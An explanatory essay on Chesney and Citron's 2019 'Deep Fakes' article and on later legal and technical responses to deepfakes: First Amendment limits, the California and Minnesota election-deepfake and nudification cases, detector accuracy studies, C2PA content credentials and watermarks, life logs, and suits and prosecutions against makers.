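# Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron on legal and technical responses to deepfakes

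## The 2019 article and the limits free speech sets

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or audio recording of a real person, made with machine learning. The word first referred to pornography with celebrities' faces swapped in. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), an article in the California Law Review, the American law professors Robert (Bobby) Chesney and Danielle Citron broadened it to cover all hyper-realistic digital falsification. They survey the harm deepfakes can do, then the responses open to courts, regulators, companies and the security services, and conclude that no single response will be enough.

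Chesney teaches at the University of Texas, co-founded the national-security law site Lawfare, and has written mostly on subjects like detention, targeting and covert action. Citron, then at Boston University and later at the University of Virginia, came to the topic from studying online abuse, the subject of her book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014). The article reflects both interests. Some of its remedies suit a woman whose former partner posts fake pornography of her, and others suit a government under attack from a foreign intelligence service.

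Chesney and Citron developed their argument in public before the law review published the finished version. Chesney and Citron's *Deepfakes* (2018), a Lawfare post of February 21, already covered their main worries briefly. Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2018), a 68-page draft, followed in July. They then presented the argument to foreign-policy readers in an essay in the January/February 2019 issue of Foreign Affairs.

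Most of the harms Chesney and Citron describe come from people believing a fake, but one comes from people doubting a real recording. Once the public knows that software can fabricate a recording, a politician caught on a genuine tape can call it a deepfake, and some listeners will accept the excuse. Chesney and Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows with public education, because a campaign that teaches people to doubt fakes also gives them a reason to doubt real recordings. The Lawfare post described the idea but didn't name it. In 2019 it was still a prediction, which they supported with research on how people dismiss unwelcome facts and with the success of the phrase "fake news".

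Part III of the article, on remedies, starts with technology for detecting fakes or certifying originals. It then turns to law, covering an outright ban, civil suits, and criminal charges. It goes on to federal agencies, military and covert action, sanctions, and what private companies might sell or do voluntarily. The discussion of the ban shapes most of the legal part, because if the state cannot forbid deepfakes as such, it has to address each harmful kind separately.

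### The case against a flat ban

A flat ban would forbid making or sharing deepfakes, whatever their purpose or effect. Before considering whether a ban would be constitutional, Chesney and Citron object to it as policy because much digital alteration is harmless or useful. A ban would prohibit routine edits that make footage clearer, and it would discourage experiments in teaching and art. Elsewhere in the article, they mention synthetic speech for people who have lost their voices to ALS and the digital recreation of the late Peter Cushing in *Rogue One*.

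Chesney and Citron also reject a narrower ban that would punish only makers who intend to deceive and who cause serious harm. Someone would have to decide what the maker intended, and in politics that person may well be partisan. Chesney and Citron cite the legal scholar James Weinstein's point that officials hostile to a speaker's views will more readily conclude that the speaker knew a statement was false, while friendly officials will see an honest mistake. Parodies of people in office would be at risk. The argument is strong for political speech but weaker for everything else, since prosecutors judge truth and intent in every fraud case and Chesney and Citron do not object to fraud law.

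Chesney and Citron base their constitutional argument on two Supreme Court decisions. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner had won damages over a newspaper advertisement that contained some factual errors. The Court threw out the verdict and held that a public official can recover damages for a false statement about official conduct only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Chesney and Citron take from this the principle that some false speech needs protection, because punishing it would deter people from saying true things. That is fair, but *Sullivan* helps the maker of a deepfake less than it may seem to, because someone who clones a senator's voice generally knows that the senator never said the words.

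*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) matters more. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water-district board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. A federal statute, the Stolen Valor Act, made that lie a crime whether or not it fooled or hurt anyone. Six justices voted to strike the statute down, but they could not agree on why:

- Justice Kennedy, writing for a plurality of four, refused to treat falsity alone as enough to remove protection. Earlier cases that had spoken of worthless falsehoods involved defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm". He applied the most demanding scrutiny, and the statute failed it, partly because public ridicule had already answered the lie and a database of medal winners could expose the next one.
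- Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, used a milder test that weighs the damage to speech against the government's aim. He thought a narrower statute, one that asked for proof of specific harm, might pass.
- Justice Alito, for three dissenters, would have upheld the law, on the view that false factual statements which do real harm and serve no legitimate interest deserve no protection. Even he made an exception for subjects such as history and the social sciences, where letting the state punish falsehood would endanger true speech as well.

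Chesney and Citron reach the right result but simplify the reasoning a little. They say the plurality allows punishment where the speaker intended a legally cognizable harm, but Kennedy wrote of harm associated with the false statement and set no such rule about intent. They also report a consensus that laws against false statements on politics, history and other public matters require strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Breyer said only that such laws have called for strict scrutiny in many contexts, and Alito, who shared the concern about them, named no test. A flat ban would still fail under Kennedy's opinion and very probably under Breyer's. The second mistake matters for narrower laws, because Breyer saw less danger in laws about easily verifiable facts outside the sensitive subjects, and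 whether a particular person spoke particular words is often such a fact.

Chesney and Citron argue that the law can still punish speech in categories the First Amendment has never covered: defamation of private persons, fraud, true threats, incitement of imminent and likely violence, and speech integral to a crime, such as extortion or perjury. (They later note that public figures can also sue for defamation if they prove actual malice.) They also include the impersonation of officials, following the free-speech scholar Helen Norton. She argues that a lie about who is speaking takes away the listener's means of judging what the speaker says, so a law against it serves the values that free speech is supposed to serve.

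Two hypothetical videos show how the test distinguishes cases. In one, a candidate for governor, in a cloned voice, promises to appoint his golden retriever to the state supreme court. In the other, a married shopkeeper appears to kiss a stranger, and the person who made the video demands $5,000 to keep it private. A flat ban would treat the two alike, since both are realistic and false. Under *Alvarez*, falsity alone doesn't determine whether speech is protected, so a court asks whether the speech belongs to an unprotected category. The shopkeeper's video does because it is used for blackmail, and a prosecutor who can prove the threat and the demand has little need to establish whether the kiss happened.

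The golden retriever video fits no category of unprotected speech. Nobody loses money, and if viewers can see the joke, the video asserts no fact that could defame anyone. Because it concerns a candidate, a ban would have to survive strict scrutiny. Fair elections are a compelling interest, but the state has less restrictive ways to protect them, starting with the candidate's own reply. Election-deepfake laws are meant for a different kind of video, such as a plausible confession to bribery released the night before the vote. Defamation law may reach that video, but only months later, and the candidate has no time to reply.

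### Lies about elections

Chesney and Citron doubted that such laws would survive. They cited *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982). A Kentucky candidate had promised voters that he would take a lower salary, and a state appeals court voided his election, treating the promise as an illegal inducement. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the fear that voters might choose badly does not justify limiting speech. The case is only loosely comparable to deepfakes, because nobody had shown that the candidate spoke in bad faith.

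Two later disputes come closer. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court decided only that an anti-abortion group could challenge Ohio's law against false campaign statements without first being prosecuted. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down that law in 2016. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false claims about ballot questions, largely because opponents could answer the claims. Chesney and Citron thought deepfakes might not change such results, but they left open the possibility that laws against impersonating candidates could survive.

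The law professor Marc Blitz, whose work Chesney and Citron cite, would allow more regulation. He argued in 2018 that government should have more power over forgeries than over malicious false statements, and in a 2019 manuscript that deepfakes may fall outside the First Amendment altogether, especially where the state requires only a label. On his view, a false statement is testimony, so listeners can ask whether the speaker is honest, but a forged recording looks like evidence and hides the fact that anyone is speaking. That seems to capture what is distinctive about deepfakes, and it would give courts a principled reason to treat them differently from the speech in the older election cases. The argument is weakest for parody, which often relies on the same kind of imitation.

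### The state laws in court

A California case tested these limits thoroughly. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes; Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page published by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

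One of the bills, AB 2839, let any recipient sue over altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Satire was exempt only if it carried a prescribed disclaimer. On August 29, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held the law unconstitutional in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Judge John Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest, citing the fake Biden robocalls that told New Hampshire voters to stay home in 2024, but rejected the way the law pursued it. The law discriminated by viewpoint because it covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Unlike defamation law, it required no actual injury, and it allowed people whom the fake had never harmed to sue. The disclaimer could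 fill the whole screen and would "kill the joke". Mendez also found the law too vague, since California's own lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

Much of this is consistent with Chesney and Citron's argument. Mendez even described the kind of narrower law they had in mind, limited to lies about when and how to vote, to speech that actually intimidates or obstructs voters, or to suits by the candidates harmed. His treatment of labels is less favorable to Blitz's position, since he applied strict scrutiny to a compelled disclaimer too. Mendez's confidence in rebuttal is the weakest part of the ruling. California's expert testified that political deepfakes stick with viewers and spread too fast to counteract. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that crowd-sourced notes and the chatbot Grok already offer fact-checking at scale. But Chesney and Citron cite a study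 of Facebook users in which people who had read fake news almost never read the fact-check. California lost the point because the state bears the burden of proof, but a better factual record might change that result.

The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs. The same court ruled against the companion law, AB 2655, which put duties on large platforms, but on different grounds. Its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that the law is overridden by Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for users' posts. California appealed in September 2025 and, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports, asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. The latest entry on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page is the plaintiffs' answering brief of March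 11, 2026.

Minnesota's election law is harsher as written and has lasted longer. Since 2023, the state has made it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days before an election if the person sharing it knows or has reason to know it is a deepfake, lacks the depicted person's consent, and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment extended the period and required candidates who break the law to forfeit their office. Kohls challenged this statute too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Elon Musk's unlabelled repost of the Harris video.

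In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026), writing for the Eighth Circuit, decided the appeal on February 9 without reaching the First Amendment question. The court held that Kohls had no standing because the statute does not cover a video labelled as parody, which a reasonable person would not take for real. Franson had standing, since a sitting governor and a senator had apparently found the video realistic. But she had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction, and her request failed because of the delay. In its rehearing petition, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title and that the statute has no exception for labels. The objection has some force, because a lawful video arguably becomes criminal when someone reposts it without the title. The court denied rehearing, and the case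 is now awaiting possible coordination with a suit by X Corp., Musk's social media company, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

X Corp. has got no further with its challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in December 2025 that X lacked standing for its Section 230 claim because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with intent to sway an election. By September 2026 the state was asking the court to dismiss an amended complaint on similar grounds, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The statute stands because its challengers came late or could not show a threat of prosecution. If a judge reaches the merits, *281 Care* is binding precedent in that circuit, and Minnesota will probably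 need something like Blitz's distinction to overcome it.

A second Minnesota law lets the state fine companies whose products "nudify" real people by generating fake nude images of them. It was enacted on May 7, 2026, with only one legislator voting against it. Musk's AI company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused a temporary restraining order on July 31, citing the company's delay in suing, and Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. The US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

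The state's own account, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes Frank as finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. In its brief on the First Amendment, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that xAI was challenging the whole law and so had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. California had made a similar argument for AB 2839 and lost, because Mendez found viewpoint bias in every application. A nudification ban is easier to defend on that point because it doesn't favor a side in an election, and because rebuttal can't fix the harm, since a fake nude humiliates its subject even when everyone knows it is fake. The harder issue is that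 the ban regulates a tool rather than a particular harmful image. Chesney and Citron discuss liability for the people who make harmful deepfakes and the platforms that host them, and a law aimed at the company supplying the software goes further. Frank's September ruling left the law in force while the suit proceeds.

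## Proving a recording false: detectors, signed originals and life logs

Almost every remedy for a deepfake requires someone to show first that the recording is false. The person depicted knows it is, but an employer or a judge has only the recording and a denial, which a guilty person might also give. *Deep Fakes* considers three kinds of proof. Software might find signs of forgery in the file. Cameras might certify genuine recordings as they make them, so that an uncertified one looks suspect. Or people might record their own lives so thoroughly that they could disprove a fake. Chesney and Citron doubted that detection or certification would arrive in time, and they worried that constant self-recording would erode privacy if it became common.

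### Detectors

Chesney and Citron thought fast, generally effective detection would go a long way toward solving the problem, but they had reasons not to count on it. Detection software would have to keep pace with every improvement in forgery. Platforms might run it on what people post, but that would not help the victim of a fake that reaches only a few people, such as a spouse or a hiring manager. Some viewers would still believe a fake after a detector had exposed it, because it fits what they already think.

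Chesney and Citron also relied on two experts. Hany Farid, who pioneered the PhotoDNA software for blocking child sexual abuse images, had told *Wired* that forensic tools that could conclusively tell real from fake were decades away. David Gunning, who managed a detection project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was worried about generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN improves a forging program by training it against a second program that tries to spot forgeries. Gunning said that a GAN given every known detection technique could in theory learn to pass them all, though he added that nobody knew whether there was a limit. In their Foreign Affairs essay, *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, Chesney and Citron gave the example of a program, announced by researchers in June 2018, that caught deepfakes by their abnormal blinking. A forger could respond by training on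 footage of people blinking normally.

Gunning's argument is strongest against a detector that forgers can copy or query at will. A detector could stay effective longer if its owner kept it private, but few victims could use it.

Most current detectors are neural networks trained on large sets of genuine and fake files. The network scores each file, and the software labels the file fake if the score passes a threshold. Some image detectors rely on traces that generators leave when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. Others use frequency patterns or features taken from general-purpose vision models. But a network may learn to rely on any difference between the two training sets, even an incidental one, such as the quirks of an obsolete generator or the way the files were compressed.

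In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on files that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged in 2024 as possible fakes. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. A team of seven labelled each file by tracing its source, reading professional fact-checks and looking for signs of fakery, such as lips out of step with speech.

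Chandra and colleagues reported AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine file; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Nine detectors that anyone can download had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data in their original publications, but scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection. Commercial products did better, with the best reaching 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped set some of the labels. When the labellers could not trace a clip, they called it fake only if at least two commercial audio detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would get at least 90% right, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of files, although two analysts can agree and both be wrong.

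Careful tuning can reverse some of that collapse. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the weak image detectors more carefully and reached 81% on the same benchmark, close to the best commercial product. But developers have to keep retuning detectors as forgeries change. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 fake images with recent methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tried scored an AUC above 0.60. Ordinary JPEG compression could make the results significantly worse.

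The most recent results look similar. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, collected clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and added fakes from 26 generation methods. One detector was 99% accurate on a standard laboratory set but only 69% accurate on the social-media clips. Heavy skin smoothing, a common beauty filter that people use without meaning to deceive, raised the share of genuine images that another detector misclassified as fake from 27% to 39%. Training on the new collection improved the detectors, which again suggests that outdated training data causes much of the problem.

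Accuracy can also mislead because it depends on what share of the test files are fake. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. They point out that a program that answers "fake" every time would score 79%. On a large platform, most files are likely to be genuine. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 files and 1% are fake. A detector that is right about 95% of the fakes and 95% of the genuine files catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine files. Only about 16% of its 59,000 flags are correct.

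The same calculation works for detectors that researchers have measured. The best commercial image detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* caught 71% of fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Since well over half of the test images were fake, those figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1% of genuine images.

| Detector | Fakes caught, of 10,000 | Genuine files flagged, of 990,000 | Share of flags that are right |
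|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 95% accurate on both kinds | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Best commercial image detector, Chandra and colleagues | 7,100 | about 10,000 | about 40% |
| Detector in the skin-smoothing test, before smoothing, Yang and colleagues | 7,830 | 268,290 | 3% |

A cautious detector can therefore be more useful even though it misses more fakes. A flag is also more likely to be right when someone already has reason to suspect the recording. If half the clips a newsroom checks are fake, 95% of the hypothetical detector's flags are right. Detection is better suited to examining a disputed recording than to scanning everything people post, and even then a verdict that is wrong one time in five will not settle a serious accusation. A false alarm on a genuine recording would also make it easier for a guilty person to dismiss the recording as fake and so benefit from the liar's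 dividend.

### Signed files and watermarks

A provenance system attaches evidence of origin to a genuine recording. In 2019 Chesney and Citron knew of a few such projects, including ProofMode, a phone app that adds detailed metadata to footage, and the company Truepic. They expected these systems to have limited use until one became ubiquitous, withstood users' attempts to get around it, and was effective enough for the dominant platforms to build it into their screening and require it for posting. In the Foreign Affairs essay, they thought the main conditions were unlikely to be met. Device makers would hold back until the technology was cheap and in demand, and the first platform to refuse uncertified uploads would risk losing users to its rivals.

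A signature can authenticate only the file that carries it, and a forger can leave a fake unsigned. A missing signature therefore becomes evidence of forgery only once nearly all genuine recordings are signed, which is a hard condition to meet.

The main standard now comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and Meta. It calls its records Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic design, which works roughly as follows:

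1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.
2. The software ties the manifest to the file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they change.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the protected contents or the manifest, the check fails.

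Leica sold the first consumer camera to do this, the M11-P, in October 2023.

A successful check proves less than the word "authenticity" suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds only two security claims in it: that a checker can detect tampering with the credentials, and changes to the file outside an "exclusion range" of bits that the signature does not protect. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature also cannot establish that the scene was true or reveal events that nobody recorded. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake and get a validly signed recording of the screen.

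Credentials are also easy to lose, since screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that a forger can strip a real credential, alter the file and sign it again, though version 2.3 of the standard reduces that risk.

A watermark lasts longer than a manifest because it sits in the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version. A neural network changes an AI-generated image too slightly for people to see, and a detector later searches for the pattern, which can survive common edits. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it can carry a pointer to one, so a checker could recover the full manifest after a platform has stripped it from the file.

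Watermarking has started to spread beyond Google. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) examined sample files from several AI companies and found a SynthID mark in images from OpenAI and Runway, but none in an image from xAI's Grok, which carried only Content Credentials. A deepfake maker can avoid both by using a generator that adds neither.

Platforms have handled even marked files badly. In October 2025 reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to see.

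Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Farid, by then also a co-founder of a detection company, concluded that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new files, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures occurred because companies read one another's marks inconsistently. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Pinterest recognized the C2PA data in OpenAI's files but missed Google's. Meta, which helps steer C2PA, did not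 appear to add Content Credentials to its own generator's output. In August 2026 Indicator tested the detection tools that new laws require AI companies to offer the public. Seven companies seemed to have none, and only one of the available tools recognized every image from its own company's generator.

These audits tested easy cases, since the testers used mainstream generators and did not try to hide anything. The industry has come closer to a common standard than Chesney and Citron expected, but Content Credentials are still optional, and platforms that strip them from uploads are far from requiring them.

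Provenance helps most when the forger has altered a real recording, because a wholly invented scene has no original to produce. *Deep Fakes* opens with an altered recording of Emma González, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She had torn up a shooting target in a *Teen Vogue* video, and someone changed the footage so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution. Journalists could debunk the fake quickly because the original was already circulating widely, and a signed original would have made that even easier.

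### Life logs

Chesney and Citron predicted that companies would sell "immutable life logs", which would let a person shown in an invented scene produce a certified alibi. The customer would wear devices that continuously record their location and surroundings, and perhaps their conversations and messages. The company would compress, encrypt and store the data, and use blockchain-based records to show that nobody had changed it. The company's sales would depend on its reputation for complete and unalterable records.

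An alibi is also of little use if it arrives after everyone has seen the fake. The company would therefore need partnerships with many platforms so that it could quickly check a video against the log when someone complained. Chesney and Citron expected politicians, celebrities and others with valuable but fragile reputations to buy the service first. They thought most individuals might refuse but that employers would be interested, because a log that protects a worker from a false accusation also lets a manager catch real misconduct. They compared this to police forces, which had already adopted dashboard cameras and then body cameras.

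Phones already supplied part of a life log in 2019, though a phone's location proves only where the phone was. Consumers can now also buy glasses that film and pendants that record conversations. But making a recording has always been easier than turning it into an alibi. A company would have to certify the recording and persuade platforms to act on it, and platforms' treatment of Content Credentials is not encouraging.

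A fake that shows no date is also hard to disprove with a life log. Suppose a video shows a senator accepting a bribe in a particular hotel at noon on May 3. A log that places her in another city at that hour disproves it. If the video shows only her face, a plain wall and an envelope, she would have to prove that the scene never took place, which requires a log with no gaps. Otherwise, the forger can suggest that it happened before she subscribed to the logging service or while the device was charging.

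A fake audio clip is harder to disprove, because only a log of everything she said could contradict it. Chesney and Citron note that companies might leave out audio, since some states make it a crime to record a conversation without everyone's consent. Altered footage of a real event is also hard to disprove, because the log would confirm that she was there. The service works best against careless forgers whose fakes indicate a specific time and place, and its customers would have an incentive to record more and more to disprove other fakes.

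That incentive makes the loss of privacy harder to limit. Chesney and Citron borrow the phrase "unraveling of privacy" from the law professor Scott Peppet. As more people give up their privacy voluntarily, others start to suspect that the holdouts have something to hide, which pushes some holdouts to give in too. A politician who denied a damaging video but had no life log would be asked why she never bought one. The service could leave people who decline it worse off than if nobody had offered it.

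People who declined to keep a life log would still appear in the logs of their friends and colleagues. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Chesney and Citron call the likely result a "massive peer-to-peer surveillance network" and think fairly few users would be enough to create it. The recordings would form what the law professor Paul Ohm calls a "database of ruin", and the companies storing them would also have great power. These companies might promise to make money only from subscriptions, but they would be tempted to use the data for marketing or sell access to parts of it.

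The police would also want access to life logs. Under the third-party doctrine, investigators traditionally needed no warrant for records that a person had handed to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the doctrine to records of which cell towers a phone had used. Chesney and Citron inferred that police would probably need a warrant to search a life log, though they called the law unclear.

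Their inference has looked stronger since the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a "geofence" warrant to make Google hand over data about phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. The data came from Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about twenty meters. The Court held that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The vote was six to three, according to *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026). The Court rejected the government's argument that obtaining a short stretch of data wasn't a search, and it refused to apply the third-party doctrine.

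A life log is more revealing than Location History, so most of that reasoning should carry over. It is less certain that the Court would again dismiss the claim that users had freely chosen to share their location. It did so partly because Google repeatedly prompted them to switch the service on, whereas someone who pays for a life log has plainly chosen it. But the Court also stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal and compared it with their emails and photographs, and a life log fits that description even better. Bystanders are probably less protected. *Chatrie* concerns a person's own phone records, while a passer-by in somebody else's recording is closer to a person filmed by a security camera, and the Court said in *Carpenter* that it was leaving the use of security cameras alone.

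A warrant requirement also would not address much of Chesney and Citron's concern. Police with a warrant could still learn more about a suspect than any earlier investigators could. They would come across unrelated offenses, including other people's, and embarrassing facts that are not crimes but could serve as leverage.

Chesney and Citron do not recommend the life-logging service. They urge caution about encouraging it and say the social cost would be "profound" if it became popular. They allow that widespread life logging might do more good than harm, particularly with laws on access, use and security, but also that it might not. They say they aim only to identify the possibility and its implications for privacy.

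The law professor Kristen Eichensehr likewise wrote that Chesney and Citron "predict" the life-log service but do not necessarily endorse it. She reviewed their draft in September 2018 for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work. The idea reminded her of Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, in which politicians wear devices that broadcast their lives all day and others then come under pressure to do the same. She suggested that a remedy found in dystopian fiction may be worse than the problem it is meant to solve.

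Her more practical objection was that life-log companies would be prime targets for hackers. Stolen logs would expose customers' private lives, and an intruder who could edit a log could defeat the purpose of the service by erasing a customer's alibi or adding an entry that seemed to confirm the fake.

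## Reaching the maker: lawsuits, prosecution, sanctions and covert action

Compensating the victim of a deepfake or punishing its maker requires more than proof that the recording is false. A plaintiff or a government must also identify the maker and have some power over him. Most of the measures *Deep Fakes* considers work against only some makers.

Chesney and Citron begin with the obstacles to a lawsuit. The file's metadata may not identify the maker, who can post anonymously through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by relaying traffic through several computers. Even a maker who is identified may live abroad, where a US court order has little practical effect. Lawsuits are expensive, and a victim has little reason to pay for one if the maker has no money for damages. Unless the court lets the victim use a pseudonym, the publicity from a lawsuit may also lead more people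 to look for a humiliating video. The blogger Mike Masnick named this the Streisand effect in 2005.

### Suing a former partner

Suppose a man takes photographs from his former girlfriend's public Instagram page, uses them to put her face into a pornographic video, and posts it online. She is a nurse, unknown outside her town, and he lives nearby. Some of the obstacles are smaller here because she has a suspect and a US court has jurisdiction over him. She still has to prove that he made or posted the video, and she needs a legal claim that fits what he did.

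Chesney and Citron think a woman depicted in a fake sex video would have three fairly strong claims against the man who made and circulated it. The first is intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. Circulating such a video would usually qualify. She could also sue for defamation, because the video is a false and damaging statement about her. As a private person, she may only have to show that he was negligent about the truth, but even the actual-malice standard for public figures would hardly protect him, since he made the fake himself. The third claim, false light, is closely related to defamation and covers someone who recklessly gives the public a harmful and false impression of another person. Some states, including Texas and Florida, do not recognize it.

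Defamation and false light claims both depend on misleading the audience. If the maker posts the video on a site for deepfakes and labels it as one, he can argue that he asserted nothing false about the victim. Emotional distress is then her safest claim, since it does not require anyone to believe the video.

Copyright helps only if she owns the rights to the photographs, and those normally belong to whoever took them. Her selfies would qualify, but pictures he took while they were together probably would not. A valid claim would let her use copyright law's takedown procedure, which may matter more to her than damages. But he could plead fair use, and Chesney and Citron found no court rulings on how that defense applies to deepfakes. She would also have to register the photographs before suing, which few people do with selfies.

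The remaining claims probably fail:

- The right of publicity compensates people whose likeness someone has used for commercial gain. He wanted revenge and earned nothing. The claim would work better against a clinic that faked her endorsement.
- Public disclosure of private facts sounds apt, but her face was already public on Instagram, and the sex scene is not a fact about her at all.
- Intrusion upon seclusion covers someone who enters a private space, which can include an email inbox. He only copied public pictures. If he had broken into her account to get them, she would have a much better case.

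### Prosecuting him

A criminal case avoids some of these problems, because a defendant with no money can still go to prison and police have investigative powers that a private plaintiff lacks. The federal cyberstalking law makes it a felony to use online services to intimidate someone in ways reasonably expected to cause substantial emotional distress. The crime carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. But the law applies to a course of conduct, which means at least two acts, so someone who posts a single video once might not be covered. He probably would be if he also sent the video to the victim's colleagues.

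Several states, including California and Texas, punish people who credibly impersonate someone online to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. Chesney and Citron think these laws may apply to deepfakes. They fit best if the maker posts the video from an account in the victim's name. If the maker posts it anonymously, a court might decide that the maker depicted the victim without impersonating them. Some states also have criminal defamation laws, which could apply if the maker knew the video was false or was reckless about it.

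Incitement laws address the risk that a deepfake will provoke violence. In a lecture in Baltimore, Chesney and Citron imagined a deepfake in which the police officers responsible for Freddie Gray's death in 2015 said they had orders to kill him. Federal law forbids using the internet to incite a riot, but the First Amendment allows such charges only when violence is imminent and likely. A fake posted while crowds were in the streets might meet that test, but one that built up hatred over several months would not, even if it contributed to later violence.

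Chesney and Citron doubted that police would enforce even the laws that covered deepfakes. State and local forces often failed to pursue cyberstalking complaints because officers lacked training in the law and in tracing abusers online. Federal prosecutors had a much better record but could not take on many cases. Chesney and Citron therefore expected only the most extreme deepfakes to attract law enforcement's attention.

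Recent prosecutions under older laws are consistent with that prediction. In July 2026 a federal court in Iowa sentenced a 20-year-old man for receiving child pornography and for 11 counts of cyberstalking. The case involved AI-generated sexual images of 13 victims under 18, and he sent screenshots of satellite views of victims' homes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026). In November a Florida man received 47 months for a fraud in which he used AI to imitate a popular streamer's voice. Investors lost about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Unlike these cases, the nurse's case involves neither children nor a large sum of money.

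### A new crime and a proposed right to sue

The U.S. Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which created an offense that closely fits her case. The House approved the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for a separate duty to remove intimate images on request.

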